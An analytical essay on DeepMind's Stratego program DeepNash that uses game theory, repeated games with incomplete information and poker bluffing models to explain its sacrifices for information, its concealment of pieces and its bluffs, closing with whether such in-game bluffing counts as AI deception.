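Blue would do better to leave both pieces alone, which scores 0, and can score more by attacking one of them with the Scout. The Scout loses to either piece, but the battle reveals the piece it attacked and therefore identifies the other one too. If the General then catches the Captain, Blue gains 3 for the Captain and loses 1 for the Scout, for a total of +2.

The capture may not be so easy. The Captain can run away or shelter beside the Marshal, and a successful capture exposes the General. Let k be the probability of catching the Captain, and let r be the cost of exposing the General. The Scout is worth spending when

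(3 − r)k > 1

If exposing the General costs nothing, Blue needs a better than one-in-three chance of catching the Captain. If it costs 1 point, Blue needs better than even odds. Once the cost reaches 2 points, the Scout isn't worth spending even if the capture is certain. (Whether to accept that exposure is a separate problem, which also comes up when a player can capture a piece without giving up anything first.)

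Now suppose Blue has no Scout nearby and attacks with a Major worth 5 points. Half the time, the Major takes the Captain and gains 3. The other half, it loses to the Marshal, but Blue then knows that the remaining piece is the Captain. If the General catches it, the total is −5 + 3 = −2, so the attack averages +0.5. If Blue couldn't use the information, the attack would average −1, so in this case it is worthwhile only because of the information.

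The Major attack is a gamble, but even if the Major loses, Blue learns useful information about the enemy's pieces. Someone who saw only the games in which the Major lost might conclude that Blue had planned to sacrifice it for that information. DeepNash's published position could also have come from a gamble that failed. The Scout, however, can't win its attack, so Blue's only reason to make it is to find out which piece is which.

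The example counts only the first capture, but knowing where the Marshal is remains useful for as long as it is on the board. Suppose Blue doesn't know where it is, and the General attacks ten different pieces that have moved, out of 33 equally likely candidates. The chance that one of them is the Marshal is 10/33, or about 30%, so the expected loss is 8 × 10/33 = 2.4 points. A player who has located the Marshal avoids this risk. In a short game the General might make only one or two such attacks, so locating the Marshal would be worth much less.

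### How people and earlier programs handled it

Strong human players also give up pieces to learn ranks, but they usually choose less valuable ones. Wolf recommends opening attacks with Sergeants, Lieutenants and Captains. He advises against using Scouts, because they waste their long move and gain little, and against using Miners, because they are needed later to remove Bombs. In his view, only finding the Marshal or the General makes up for losing a Major, and losing a Major to a Colonel is acceptable only if the player then captures the Colonel. Wolf says these are his own opinions and that experts may disagree.

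Some of these exchanges gain material immediately. In a pattern that Wolf calls "explore and conquer", a Captain attacks an unrevealed piece while a Colonel follows close behind the Captain. If the piece is a Major, it captures the Captain, and the Colonel then captures the Major. On de Boer's scale, the player loses 28 points and gains 41. Wolf reports that such pairs gain material on balance, although individual attempts can fail.

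Players also lose pieces on purpose for other reasons. When a Captain is about to be surrounded and has no way out, Wolf recommends sending it into the enemy lines to learn or capture whatever it can. In another of his positions, Red gives up a Sergeant so that a trapped General can move sideways. A record of pieces lost and ranks learned would look much the same in these cases, even though information was a bonus in the first and irrelevant in the second.

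In *Stratego, the art of war*, an interview published by the Delft university newspaper Delta after he won the 2007 world championship, De Boer said that losing a piece is "a complete waste" if the player forgets the rank of the piece that won. A player who remembers it will probably benefit later. He also recalled a game in which he had to guess which of seven remaining pieces was the Flag, and a wrong guess would have lost. He compared moves that had seemed odd earlier in the game with what happened afterwards, and guessed correctly.

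An exposed rank stays in the public information in DeepNash's input for the rest of the game. A lost piece is therefore never a complete waste in de Boer's sense, and self-play would reward the network for learning to use what the loss revealed. Training could teach that skill even if every loss were accidental. Once the network had learned it, risky attacks would produce better results on average, so training would make them more likely too.

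De Boer's own program, Invincible, could also use what a battle revealed. According to Wolf, it chose its moves from a set of plans instead of searching possible continuations, and the thesis includes a method for updating the odds of what each unknown piece is after a move or a battle. With this method, losing a piece to the General would also change the program's estimates for the pieces that had not fought.

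Programs that relied on search had more difficulty, because the benefit of information often comes after the last move they examine. Wolf found that most academic Stratego programs looked ahead six moves or fewer. He also gives a position in which a Sergeant needs 24 moves to trap and capture a Miner, using the rule against moving back and forth between two squares. If sacrificing a Scout had set up such a capture, a six-move search would include the loss of the Scout but not the capture that followed.

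Another approach was to fill in the hidden ranks at random many times and pick the move that did best across the samples. *Monte Carlo Stratego*, a Leiden bachelor's thesis by Mets (2008), tested a version in which the simulated moves were also random. It improved play only slightly, according to Wolf. Random players can't use what a Scout discovers, so the simulations would give the discovery no value.

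Better simulated players don't necessarily solve the problem. In the example with the Marshal and the Captain, each sample assigns a rank to both pieces. If the simulated Blue player can see those ranks, its General captures the Captain every time and Blue scores 3, or 2 if it sacrifices the Scout first. The program would therefore rate scouting as a one-point loss. In the real game, Blue doesn't know which piece is the Captain, and scouting raises the position's value from 0 to 2.

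DeepNash avoids this error because it learned from complete games in which neither side could see the other's hidden ranks. It could plausibly have learned to sacrifice pieces for information this way, but evidence that it did has to come from its moves.

### What would show a deliberate sacrifice

The team did not publish the policy or the value before each of the losing battles, which would be the most direct evidence. Suppose the value was 0.45 before DeepNash's Colonel attacked and 0.25 after the Colonel lost to the Marshal. The attack would then look like a gamble that failed. If the value had stayed at 0.45 or risen, the information gained would have been worth at least a Colonel by the network's estimate.

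DeepNash's policy would show whether the attack was a typical choice. Since its play is partly random, a single losing attack might be a move it makes only 4% of the time in that position. If it would make the attack 80% of the time, the network clearly favored it. Even then, the chance of a capture alone might justify the attack.

To separate the two motives, researchers could look for attacks that cannot win. Suppose the public information shows that an enemy piece is the Marshal, the General or a Colonel, but not which one. A Captain that attacks it is certain to lose, but the attack will reveal the piece's rank. If DeepNash often makes such attacks when the rank is unknown, and rarely makes them in similar positions where the rank is already known, information is the likely reason. The comparison would have to leave out Captains that were about to be captured anyway and attacks that opened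 a path for another piece.

It would also need a large number of games, including ones that DeepNash lost. The team chose its example to illustrate an advantage in information, and DeepNash won that game. If DeepNash had often lost a Major and a Colonel early, learned just as much and gone on to lose, the published position would be weak evidence of whether the exchange was good. Self-play could supply enough games, along with the network's policy and value at each move.

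## Why would DeepNash decline a capture to keep a piece hidden?

DeepMind did publish part of DeepNash's policy for another position from a different game against a human. DeepNash, again playing Blue, could have captured a Captain with its General. Its policy gave probability to three other moves and none to the capture. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* suggests this was probably because keeping the General's identity secret was worth more than a Captain.

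This is in one respect better evidence than the position with the lost Major and Colonel, because the policy covers all the moves DeepNash might have made, not just the one it played, and the capture wasn't among them. But the policy doesn't show why the network preferred those moves, and the team published no estimate of the position's value after the capture.

### Other reasons to leave the Captain alone

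Taking the Captain might have left the General next to the enemy Marshal, and DeepNash could then have lost its General in exchange for only a Captain. The preprint's explanation doesn't mention this risk. A picture of the board can show which pieces were close enough to strike back, but not how much that danger affected the network's choice.

The danger of recapture comes partly from revealing the piece. Before the capture, the enemy Marshal could have attacked the same piece with almost no risk of losing the battle. But by piece counts, the target had only a 1 in 33 chance of being the General and an 8 in 33 chance of being a Scout, and the attack would have exposed the Marshal to Blue's Spy. Once the capture reveals the General, the Marshal has a target worth that risk.

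Another move may have been more urgent. If the Captain had no escape, DeepNash could have dealt with a threat elsewhere first and captured the Captain later.

The preprint's statement that the capture was "not considered" may also be too strong. The network gives every legal move some probability, so a policy with only three moves must be what remained after the filters that the team applied in matches. Like the fine-tuning, the main filter dropped choices below 3%. Starting with the most likely, it then rounded the others up to multiples of 1/16 and stopped when the total reached 1. Suppose the network gave four moves probabilities of 48%, 30%, 17% and 5%. The first three would become 8/16, 5/16 and 3/16, which add up to 1, so the fourth would disappear. The network could therefore have favored the capture one time in 20 without any sign of it in the published policy. (The filter applies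 separately to the choice of piece and the choice of square.)

A second filter looked two steps ahead for obvious mistakes. It removed a move if even an optimistic estimate of the result was more than 0.05 below the value of the current position. The filter could have ruled out a capture that let a known Marshal take the General safely. It affected fewer than 1.5% of DeepNash's turns on Gravon, so it probably didn't affect this decision, but the team doesn't say.

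In some test games against people, DeepNash repeated the same threats and drew when it could have won. The team therefore changed the input that tracks how close the game is to an automatic draw, which happens after 200 moves without an attack. After 100 such moves, the network now received the value for 150. This change should have made a capture more likely.

Researchers could separate secrecy from the other explanations by giving the network the same board with the General marked as already exposed. The position after the capture would be almost identical in both versions, including any danger of recapture, but only in the original would the capture reveal the General. If marking the General as exposed raised the probability of the capture from near zero to, say, 60%, secrecy would be the likely reason for the original choice, whereas a probability still near zero would point to another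 explanation. The preprint reports no such test, so secrecy remains plausible but unconfirmed.

### What exposing the General costs

Exposing the General makes Blue's other pieces less threatening. If all 33 of Blue's movable pieces are on the board and unrevealed, an enemy Colonel that attacks a piece that has moved has a 2 in 33 (6.1%) risk of losing outright, because only the Marshal and the General beat it. Once the General is revealed, only the Marshal among the other 32 can beat the Colonel, and the risk falls to 3.1%. The opponent can also steer weaker pieces away from the General, which moves no faster than they do.

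DeepNash learned how much it loses by revealing a piece from games against a copy of itself whose input kept every revealed rank for the rest of the game. A person playing on a physical board might forget where a revealed General is, so DeepNash may hide its pieces more than it needs to against some people.

The team's rules for matches hint at how much keeping a General hidden is worth. Under one rule, the program assumes that a General will attack a known Colonel if no enemy piece can recapture, so a piece that passes up such a chance is no longer treated as a possible General. The team found that this and two similar assumptions about the Spy and the Marshal held very often in self-play, though not always. None of the three covers attacks on Captains. On de Boer's scale, a Colonel is worth 59 points and a Captain 28. If DeepNash left the Captain alone for secrecy, keeping the General hidden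 was worth more than 28 points in that position, and it is usually worth less than 59 when the capture is safe. This is a loose estimate, because it compares one position with a rule of thumb for many.

Celsius1.1, a program from a 2012 Australian university competition, took the opposite approach. It won about 17 of its 800 games against DeepNash, mostly by capturing early with a high-ranking piece to build up a lead in material. DeepNash won 97.9% of the games. This result is consistent with the idea that revealing a piece is a serious disadvantage, although Celsius1.1 probably had other weaknesses.

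### Using a secret gives it away

Game theorists have studied the same dilemma in much simpler games. In the 1960s, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed a theory of repeated games with incomplete information in reports for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In their standard model, two players play the same small game repeatedly, but only one knows its payoffs.

*Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) explains the theory with an example that has two possible states, A and B. A fair coin decides which one holds for the entire game, and only the row player learns the result. In each round, the row player chooses Top or Bottom while the column player chooses Left or Right. The row player then scores the points shown in the table, and the column player loses the same number.

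| | State A, Left | State A, Right | State B, Left | State B, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both players see the choices after each round, but they don't add up the points until the end. The column player can therefore learn about the state only from what the row player does.

The row player's obvious plan, choosing Top in state A and Bottom in state B, reveals the state in the first round. The column player doesn't yet know the state in that round, so either choice gives the row player an even chance of scoring, worth 1/2 on average. In every later round, the column player chooses Right if the first move was Top and Left if it was Bottom, so the row player never scores again.

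The row player could instead ignore the secret and toss a coin in every round to choose between Top and Bottom. If the column player chooses Left, the row player scores only if the state is A and the coin picks Top, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If the column player chooses Right, the row player scores only if the state is B and the coin picks Bottom, which also has a probability of 1/4. The column player learns nothing from the coin tosses, so every round is worth 1/4.

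Over 100 rounds, the row player earns 0.5 points by using the secret from the start and 25 by ignoring it. If the row player knows that round 100 is the last, ignoring the secret for 99 rounds and using it in the final one earns slightly more, 99 × 1/4 + 1/2 = 25.25, because the column player has no later round in which to respond.

### When to reveal everything, part or nothing

Aumann and Maschler's main theorem gives the best long-run result for any game of this kind. Let p be the column player's probability that the state is A, and let u(p) be the average score per round that the row player can guarantee without using the secret. In the example, u(p) = p(1 − p), which is 1/4 when p = 1/2.

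Imagine drawing the graph of u and stretching a string tightly over the top of it. The theorem states that the height of the string at p is the value of the game per round when the game is very long. The row player can guarantee that much, and the column player can prevent the row player from getting more. (The mathematical name for the string is the concavification of u, the smallest concave function that is never below it.)

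The string also determines how much the row player should reveal. If it touches the curve at p, they should reveal nothing. If it passes above the curve at p, they should reveal just enough at the start to move the column player's belief to one of the two points where the string meets the curve. After that, they should play as if they knew only what the column player now believes. If the two points are 0 and 1, the row player reveals the whole secret at the start.

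Renault gives an example of each case, all with even odds between the two states:

| Game | Score for revealing nothing | Score for revealing everything | Best long-run plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-row game | −1/4 | 0 | Reveal everything and score 0 |
| The game above | 1/4 | 0 | Reveal nothing and score 1/4 |
| Three-column game | 0 | 0 | Reveal part and score 1 |

In the safe-row game, the row player loses a point if the players choose Bottom and Right in state A, or Top and Left in state B. Every other result scores 0. The row player can avoid all losses by choosing Top in state A and Bottom in state B. This reveals the state, but the column player can't use that information.

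In the three-column game, the column player has a third choice, Middle. In state A, the row player gets 4 if the column player chooses Left and 0 if they choose Middle, and in state B these values are swapped. If the column player chooses Right, the row player gets 2 for matching the state (Top in A or Bottom in B) and −2 otherwise. A column player who knows the state can hold the row player to 0 by choosing Middle in A and Left in B, but one who has learned nothing can do the same by always choosing Right.

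The row player can score more by giving a hint about the state. The row player picks Top with probability 3/4 in state A and 1/4 in state B, then repeats the same row for the rest of the game. When the column player sees Top, the probability of state A rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Left then gives the row player 3 on average, while Middle and Right each give 1, so the row player averages at least 1 whichever column the other player chooses. If the row player picks Bottom, the same argument applies with the states reversed.

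The row player can't keep benefiting from the secret because every choice that depends on it changes the column player's belief. Over the whole game, the expected sum of the squared changes in the probability of state A is at most p(1 − p), or 0.25 when p is 1/2. So the belief eventually settles, and from then on the row player makes almost no use of the secret.

The proof also gives an upper limit on how much the secret can add in a shorter game. In the two-state example with T rounds, the row player's average can be at most 1/√T above 1/4. For 100 rounds, that is at most 0.35 a round, or 35 points in total. The average falls from 1/2 for one round to 3/8 for two, and approaches 1/4 as the game gets longer.

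### How far the theory applies to Stratego

A Stratego piece keeps its rank for the whole game, just as the state stays the same in the repeated game, and the opponent learns about the rank by watching how the player acts. Taking the Captain with the General is like scoring 1/2 in the first round, while leaving it alone is like tossing the coin, because the player passes up a gain that depends on the General's rank.

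The safe-row game also has a rough counterpart in Stratego. Once the enemy Marshal is gone, no movable piece can beat a player's General, which at worst is exchanged for the enemy General. The opponent can still avoid an exposed General but can't hunt it down, so the player has much less reason to hide it.

The comparison is weaker for scoring. The repeated game is scored every round, and the row player has the same choices each time, whereas Stratego has one final result and a captured Captain never returns. Blue should therefore take the Captain with the General if doing so raises its chance of winning, however much it reveals. If the capture opens a clear path to the Flag, hiding the General no longer matters. If Blue already has a 95% chance of winning, the capture can add at most five percentage points, and exposing the General might lower that chance by more.

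Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) extended the theory to payoffs other than a long-run average, as long as no finite number of rounds can affect them. The informed player can still guarantee the height of the string, but the other player can't always stop the informed player from getting more. Stratego doesn't meet the condition on payoffs, because a single move can capture the Flag and end the game.

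Stratego also differs from the standard model in that both players have secrets. Aumann and Maschler found that the long-run game may then have no single value. In an example by Mertens and Zamir that Renault describes, the first player can guarantee at most −1/4 a round, but the second player can't guarantee keeping the first player's payoff below 0. How much one player should reveal depends on what the other reveals. Stratego avoids this problem in theory because the draw rules limit its length, and a finite game of this kind always has a value.

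Exposing a piece is riskier when the enemy pieces that could capture it are still hidden. If the enemy Marshal is unrevealed, any unidentified piece that approaches an exposed General might be the Marshal. Revealing the General is less risky once Blue has located the Marshal, as DeepNash had in the position where it was behind in material, because the General then has a better chance of staying out of reach. Capturing an unrevealed piece also partly makes up for the exposure by telling Blue something about the enemy army, but capturing a Captain that Blue has already identified gives it no such information.

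Keeping a piece hidden in Stratego is useful only until the game ends. Suppose keeping the General hidden is worth an average of 0.2 points per move on de Boer's scale. With 200 moves left, the secret is worth 40 points, so the General should not capture a 28-point Captain. With 100 moves left, the secret is worth only 20 points, so the General should capture the Captain.

This calculation assumes the secret will last. If there is a 1% chance on each move that something else, such as an attack by an enemy Scout, exposes the General, it will stay hidden for an average of only about 87 of the next 200 moves. The secret is then worth about 17 points, and the General should take the Captain even with 200 moves to go.

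Keeping the General hidden may also let it capture a more valuable piece later, much as the row player gains by saving the secret for the last round. Suppose that taking a 28-point Captain would lead the opponent to keep every Colonel away from the General. If that were the only drawback, the player should wait when the General's chance of catching a 59-point Colonel later is above 28/59, or about 47%.

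Revealing a piece can do more harm late in a game than at the start, even though the opponent has fewer moves left to use the information. For example, Blue's only unrevealed movable pieces might be the General and a Scout. An enemy Major that attacks one of them has an even chance of losing. If the General captures a Captain, it reveals itself and also identifies the Scout, which the Major can then attack safely. But the General can't wait forever, because in DeepNash's games 200 moves without an attack would turn a winning position into a draw.

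## Why did DeepNash bluff with low pieces, and what did the bluffs gain?

DeepMind published three positions in which DeepNash appeared to bluff, all from games against people on Gravon. In one, DeepNash used a Scout to chase a Colonel, which a Scout cannot capture. The chase worked because the opponent didn't know the Scout's rank and had to consider that it might be the Marshal.

A bluff like this is easier to recognize than a sacrifice for information. When DeepNash lost its own Colonel in the earlier example, it may have been trying to win the battle. But a Scout always loses to a Colonel, so a player has little reason to chase a Colonel with a Scout unless the opponent might mistake the Scout for a stronger piece.

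### Three bluffs against people

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* calls DeepNash's chase of the opponent's exposed Colonel a positive bluff, which means moving a weak unrevealed piece as if it were strong. DeepNash had lost its General, as Perolat and colleagues mention in their later article, so only its Marshal could beat the Colonel. The opponent led the chaser towards a hidden Spy, which captures the Marshal if it attacks first. The Spy attacked, but the chaser was a Scout, and the opponent lost the Spy.

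DeepNash had risked a Scout, worth 6 points on de Boer's scale, to remove the Spy, the only piece that could attack its Marshal and win. The opponent lost the Spy when the ambush failed, which made DeepNash's Marshal safer for the rest of the game. Against any piece that had moved, the Marshal's worst result was now an exchange with the enemy Marshal.

DeepNash had lost its General earlier, which helped it here. A Spy loses to a General, so if DeepNash had still had its General, the opponent would have had more reason to doubt that an ambush would work.

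Perolat and colleagues write that the human was "convinced" the chaser was the Marshal, and also that the human thought this "most likely". The ambush could make sense with much less confidence. Suppose the Marshal is worth 100 points and the Spy 25, and let p be the probability that the chaser is the Marshal. The ambush then gains an average of

100p − 25(1 − p)

which is positive whenever p is above 20%. A player who thought there was a one-in-three chance of catching the Marshal would be right to try. DeepMind's researchers don't report asking the player, so their account of what the player believed seems to be an inference from the moves.

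The second example is a negative bluff, in which a player moves a strong unrevealed piece as if it were weak. DeepNash moved its unrevealed Marshal, and the opponent attacked it with a known Colonel and lost the Colonel, worth 59 points on de Boer's scale. According to the preprint, the opponent assumed the piece was weaker, perhaps the Spy approaching the opponent's own Marshal.

This account is a little confusing because the preprint also reports that the opponent interpreted the Marshal's movement as a positive bluff, in which a weak piece pretends to be strong. If so, DeepNash was moving its Marshal as one would expect, and the opponent didn't believe the threat. But a piece that heads for the enemy Marshal can also look like a Spy, and a Marshal that imitates a Spy is pretending to be weak. To decide between these readings, we would need to know how DeepNash usually moves its Marshal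 and Spy in similar positions.

In the third example, DeepNash brought an unrevealed Scout close to the enemy Marshal, where it could pass for the Spy. A few moves later, DeepNash's Major captured a Lieutenant. The capture gained material and stopped the Lieutenant from taking the Scout, which would have shown that the piece wasn't the Spy.

The preprint doesn't explain exactly how the Scout helped, but the rules suggest two possibilities. A Spy can capture an enemy Marshal that ends its move next to it, so a suspected Spy makes the squares around it dangerous for the Marshal. If the Major took the Lieutenant on one of those squares, the Marshal couldn't safely recapture. Alternatively, the opponent may have sent the Lieutenant to capture the supposed Spy, with the Major waiting for it.

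This example is the weakest evidence about what a person believed, because the preprint notes only that the Scout could be "easily interpreted as a Spy", not that the opponent interpreted it that way.

### How often did DeepNash bluff?

DeepMind's team chose these positions from about 50 ranked matches to illustrate what DeepNash could do, and all three bluffs succeeded. A failed bluff, such as a Scout being captured by the Colonel it was chasing, would have made a poor illustration. The team didn't publish how often DeepNash bluffed or how often opponents caught its bluffs.

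Still, the Scout's chase is unlikely to have been a product of random play. In matches, DeepNash's filters dropped choices with probabilities below 3%. If a chase lasted five moves and each had only a 4% chance, the whole chase would have a probability of about one in ten million. The preprint's text doesn't give the length of this chase, but a long one would mean that the network repeatedly gave the chasing moves a substantial probability.

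It would be useful to know how often DeepNash would chase a Colonel if the board stayed the same but the chasing piece had a different rank. If it would chase 90% of the time with a Marshal, 45% with a Scout and 2% with a Miner, that would suggest it imitates the Marshal selectively, using pieces whose loss would matter little. If the three figures were nearly equal, DeepNash might simply chase Colonels with whatever piece is nearby.

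Even a full count from the Gravon games would not quite measure what DeepNash learned in self-play, because the team added a rule for matches to limit repeated threats, which annoyed human opponents. DeepNash could make three of these threats as usual, but after that it could make only one more at a time with the same piece in the same small area. If the threatened piece retreated, DeepNash had to do something else unless its policy offered no alternative.

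### Why bluff at all?

Game theorists have shown that bluffing can be analyzed mathematically, although people often think of it as a matter of psychology. Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* notes that this reputation supposedly put poker beyond the reach of mathematics. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already analyzed bluffing in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), where they gave two motives for it.

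One reason to bluff is to look strong when you are weak. A poker player with a poor hand makes a large bet, and the opponent may fold a better one. Another reason is to look weak when you are strong. If a player bets only with good hands, opponents will learn to fold whenever they bet. Occasional bluffs give opponents a reason to call, so the player wins more with good hands. Even a failed bluff can therefore be part of a profitable strategy.

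Ferguson and Ferguson's *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models* describes a simple version of von Neumann's poker game. Each player puts 1 unit into the pot and receives a random number between 0 and 1 as a hand. The first player can check or bet. If the first player checks, the higher number wins the pot. If the first player bets, the second can fold or call by matching the bet.

When the bet is 2 units, the same size as the pot, the first player should bet with the best two-ninths of hands and the worst ninth, and check with everything in between. One bet in three is therefore a bluff. The second player should call with the best four-ninths of hands. If both play this way, the first player wins an average of 1/9 of a unit per game.

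All of that profit depends on bluffing. Suppose the first player bets only with hands above a certain cutoff, and the second player knows the cutoff. The second player can then call only with hands that have at least a one-in-three chance of winning. If the first player bets with a fraction w of hands, they lose w²/3 on average, so without bluffing they can at best break even, by never betting.

The first player should bluff with the very worst hands. Ferguson and Ferguson explain that a bluff with any weak hand will probably lose if the opponent calls, so it matters little in that case which one the player uses. But a middling hand has a reasonable chance of winning after a check, while a terrible hand has almost none, so the player gives up less by bluffing with the terrible hand.

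The choice of bluffing hands changes in an earlier model by the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a player who doesn't bet must fold. Weak hands then have no other use, so the player can bluff with any of them. The strongest of them are slightly better, because they may win if the opponent mistakenly calls with an even worse hand.

Stratego is closer to von Neumann's model, since a piece that isn't used to bluff can still do other things. A Captain and a Scout both lose to a Colonel, but the Captain is worth 28 points on de Boer's scale, compared with 6 for the Scout, and can beat many more pieces. A player who wants to chase a Colonel with a piece that can't beat it should therefore usually choose a Scout. Perolat and colleagues also point out that DeepNash was risking only a minor piece.

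In von Neumann's solution, the player always bluffs with the worst ninth of hands. The player doesn't need to choose at random when to bluff, because the deal is random and the opponent still can't tell whether a particular bet is a bluff. Norman shows in *Bluffing as a mixed strategy* that this solution no longer works if the first player can choose among many bet sizes, and gives a modified solution in which the player bluffs at random with weak hands. Random bluffing also makes sense when the weak hands are all alike, as Scouts are.

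### A chase by a Marshal or a Scout

A small game shows how often a Scout should bluff. Blue has an unrevealed piece near an exposed Red Colonel. Both players know the piece is the Marshal with probability 1/5 and otherwise a Scout, but only Blue knows which it is. Blue scores 0 for leaving the Colonel alone. If Blue chases, Red can retreat or attack the chaser with the Colonel. The table gives the points Blue gains, and Red loses the same number.

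| Blue's piece | Red retreats | Red attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Marshal | +1 | +5 |
| Scout | +1 | −1 |

The Marshal should always chase because Blue gains whether or not Red retreats. But if Scouts never chase, Red knows that any chaser is the Marshal, so Red always retreats. Blue then averages 1/5 × 1 = 0.2 points.

If Scouts always chase, the chase tells Red nothing, and the chaser is a Scout 80% of the time. Red should attack, and Blue averages

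1/5 × 5 − 4/5 × 1 = 0.2

So Blue gets the same result from never bluffing as from bluffing every time. The best strategy is in between.

Let q be the probability that a piece is the Marshal once Red sees it chase. Retreating costs Red 1 point, while attacking costs an average of

5q − (1 − q) = 6q − 1

The two costs are equal when q = 1/3. Red should retreat if q is higher and attack if it is lower. Marshals make up one-fifth of the pieces and always chase. If Scouts chase half the time, 100 positions would produce 20 chases by Marshals and 40 by Scouts, so q is 1/3.

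Red also has to mix its responses. If Red attacks half the time, a chasing Scout gains 1 point as often as it loses 1, so Blue has no reason to chase with Scouts more or less often. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The table shows what happens on average in 100 positions.

| What happens | Number of times | Blue's total points |
|---|---|---|
| Marshal chases and Red retreats | 10 | +10 |
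| Marshal chases and Red attacks | 10 | +50 |
| Scout chases and Red retreats | 20 | +20 |
| Scout chases and Red attacks | 20 | −20 |
| Scout does not chase | 40 | 0 |

Blue gains 60 points in total, or 0.6 per position, three times as much as without bluffing. The Scouts' chases add up to zero, so the whole improvement comes from the Marshal's 20 chases, which earn 60 points instead of 20 because Red can no longer safely retreat every time. This gain reflects von Neumann and Morgenstern's second motive for bluffing, and it resembles DeepNash's second example, in which the opponent attacked the Marshal with a Colonel.

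The results also show why we can learn little about a strategy from a few selected bluffs. Half of the Scouts' chases fail, so counting only the successful ones would make it look as if Scouts gained a point every time. Counting all of the Scouts' chases would make bluffing with them look pointless, because the benefit appears only when the Marshal's chases are included too.

Self-play can produce this strategy without any concept of lying. If Scouts chase only a quarter of the time, half of all chasers are Marshals, so Red learns to retreat and bluffing becomes profitable. If Scouts chase three-quarters of the time, Red loses only half a point on average by attacking, so Red learns to attack and the bluffs start to lose. R-NaD is meant to stop play from cycling between these extremes.

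### How the stakes affect bluffing

Poker players face a similar calculation. *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* gives a formula for a player who can raise by 1 unit when the pot contains K. If the player appears to have the winning hand with probability P, the proportion of losing hands that should bluff is

1 / (1 + K) × P / (1 − P)

The opponent should call with probability K/(1 + K), which is one half when the raise equals the pot (K = 1). Red also attacks half the time in the chase game, because a successful bluff there gains as much as a failed one loses.

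With P = 1/5, however, the poker player should bluff with only one losing hand in eight, while Blue should chase with half of its Scouts. Blue can bluff more often because its opponent loses more by challenging a strong piece. Red loses 5 points by attacking the Marshal, while the poker player's opponent loses 2 units, the pot and the call, by calling a strong hand.

The payoffs in the chase game are only illustrative, but de Boer's scale provides a rough check. A Colonel is worth about ten Scouts on that scale, and each army starts with eight Scouts and one Marshal. Assuming only those nine pieces could be the chaser, Scouts should chase 56% of the time if making the Colonel retreat were worth one Scout. If a retreat were worth two Scouts, they should chase 33% of the time, and Red should attack two-thirds of the time. The correct rate of bluffing in Stratego therefore varies with the position,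 and DeepNash would need to adjust to it.

The original game also leaves out what Blue loses when its Marshal wins a battle and exposes itself. Suppose that exposure costs 2 points, so the Marshal gains only 3 when Red attacks. An attack on a piece that is the Marshal with probability q now costs Red an average of

3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1

When q = 1/2, this equals the 1 point Red loses by retreating. Half of all chasers must therefore be Marshals, so Scouts should chase only a quarter of the time. Red still attacks half the time, and Blue averages 0.4 points instead of 0.6.

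The exposure cost applies only to the Marshal, but it makes Blue bluff less with Scouts. If Blue kept chasing with Scouts half the time, Red would do better to attack every chaser, and Blue's average would fall to 0.2. Once the exposure cost reaches 4 points, attacking the Marshal is no worse for Red than retreating, so Blue should stop bluffing with Scouts.

### Pretending to be weak

In the original chase game, Blue gains 5 points if Red attacks the Marshal and only 1 if Red retreats, so Blue wants Red to mistake the Marshal for a Scout. Blue doesn't have to play the Marshal differently to benefit, because bluffing with Scouts already makes Red unsure.

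To make a true negative bluff, a player would have to hold the Marshal back from an opportunity that a strong piece would normally take, so that the opponent later underestimates it. The chase game has no later turn, so the player has no reason to wait.

Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* studies a similar choice in international crises. A country that wants concessions should normally show its strength, but if war might follow anyway, it may do better to hide its strength and surprise the enemy.

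His main example is China's intervention in the Korean War in 1950. China wanted to stop American forces from advancing through North Korea, and it secretly moved in more than 300,000 troops. In late November, the American command in the region estimated that it faced no more than about 70,000. The American-led offensive collapsed when the Chinese troops counterattacked, but by hiding them, China had given up its chance to prevent the fighting with an open show of force.

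In Slantchev's model, one side knows whether it is strong or weak and makes a demand. If the other side rejects the demand, it must fight a war and decide whether to pay for extra forces. Suppose those forces would reduce a strong opponent's chance of winning from 80% to 50%, and a weak opponent's from 40% to 30%. If winning is worth 1 and the forces cost 0.2, they are worth buying only when the opponent is more likely to be strong than weak.

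If there is going to be a war, the strong side therefore wants its opponent to think it is weak. In the equilibria Slantchev describes, the strong side sometimes makes a large demand that reveals its strength, and sometimes makes the same modest demand as a weak side would. The modest demand gets it less if the opponent accepts, but if war comes, the opponent hasn't bought the extra forces.

A Stratego player who lets a Colonel pass by the Marshal makes a similar trade, giving up an immediate threat to the Colonel for a chance to capture it when it attacks. DeepNash's second example could be a case of this, but only if the Marshal moved differently from how a strong piece normally would. If it moved like a strong piece and the opponent attacked because they suspected a bluff, DeepNash wouldn't have needed such a plan.

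### Was anyone deceived?

DeepMind's team cautions that it uses words like "deception" and "bluffing" because a human observer might naturally interpret the behavior that way. DeepNash's input shows which pieces an unrevealed Scout could still pass for, but nobody has shown that the program intends to create a false belief.

Several definitions of AI deception avoid this problem by not requiring intention. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define it as systematically causing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than telling the truth. They focus on whether people would call the same behavior deceptive in a human, and count the poker program Pluribus's bluffs as an example. DeepNash's Scout chase would probably count too, since most people would say a human who did the same was trying to fool the opponent.

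But the requirement to cause false beliefs is harder to meet in the chase game. At the equilibrium, Red knows how often Blue bluffs, so when it sees a chase, it concludes that there is a one-in-three chance the chaser is the Marshal. Red will sometimes attack a Marshal or run from a Scout, but its estimate of the odds is correct.

Blue's strategy gives Red useful information on average, even about Scouts. Before Blue acts, Red thinks there is a 20% chance that the piece is the Marshal. If the piece is really a Scout, it chases half the time, which misleads Red into raising that estimate to 33%. The other half of the time it doesn't chase, and Red concludes that it must be a Scout. Red's average estimate that a Scout is the Marshal therefore falls from 20% to about 17%, slightly closer to the truth.

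Blue's equilibrium strategy doesn't benefit from a gullible opponent in this game either. It averages 0.6 points whether Red always retreats, always attacks or does anything in between. To profit from a Red who always retreated, Blue would have to chase with every Scout, which would raise its average to 1 point. But if Red noticed and started attacking, Blue's average could fall to 0.2.

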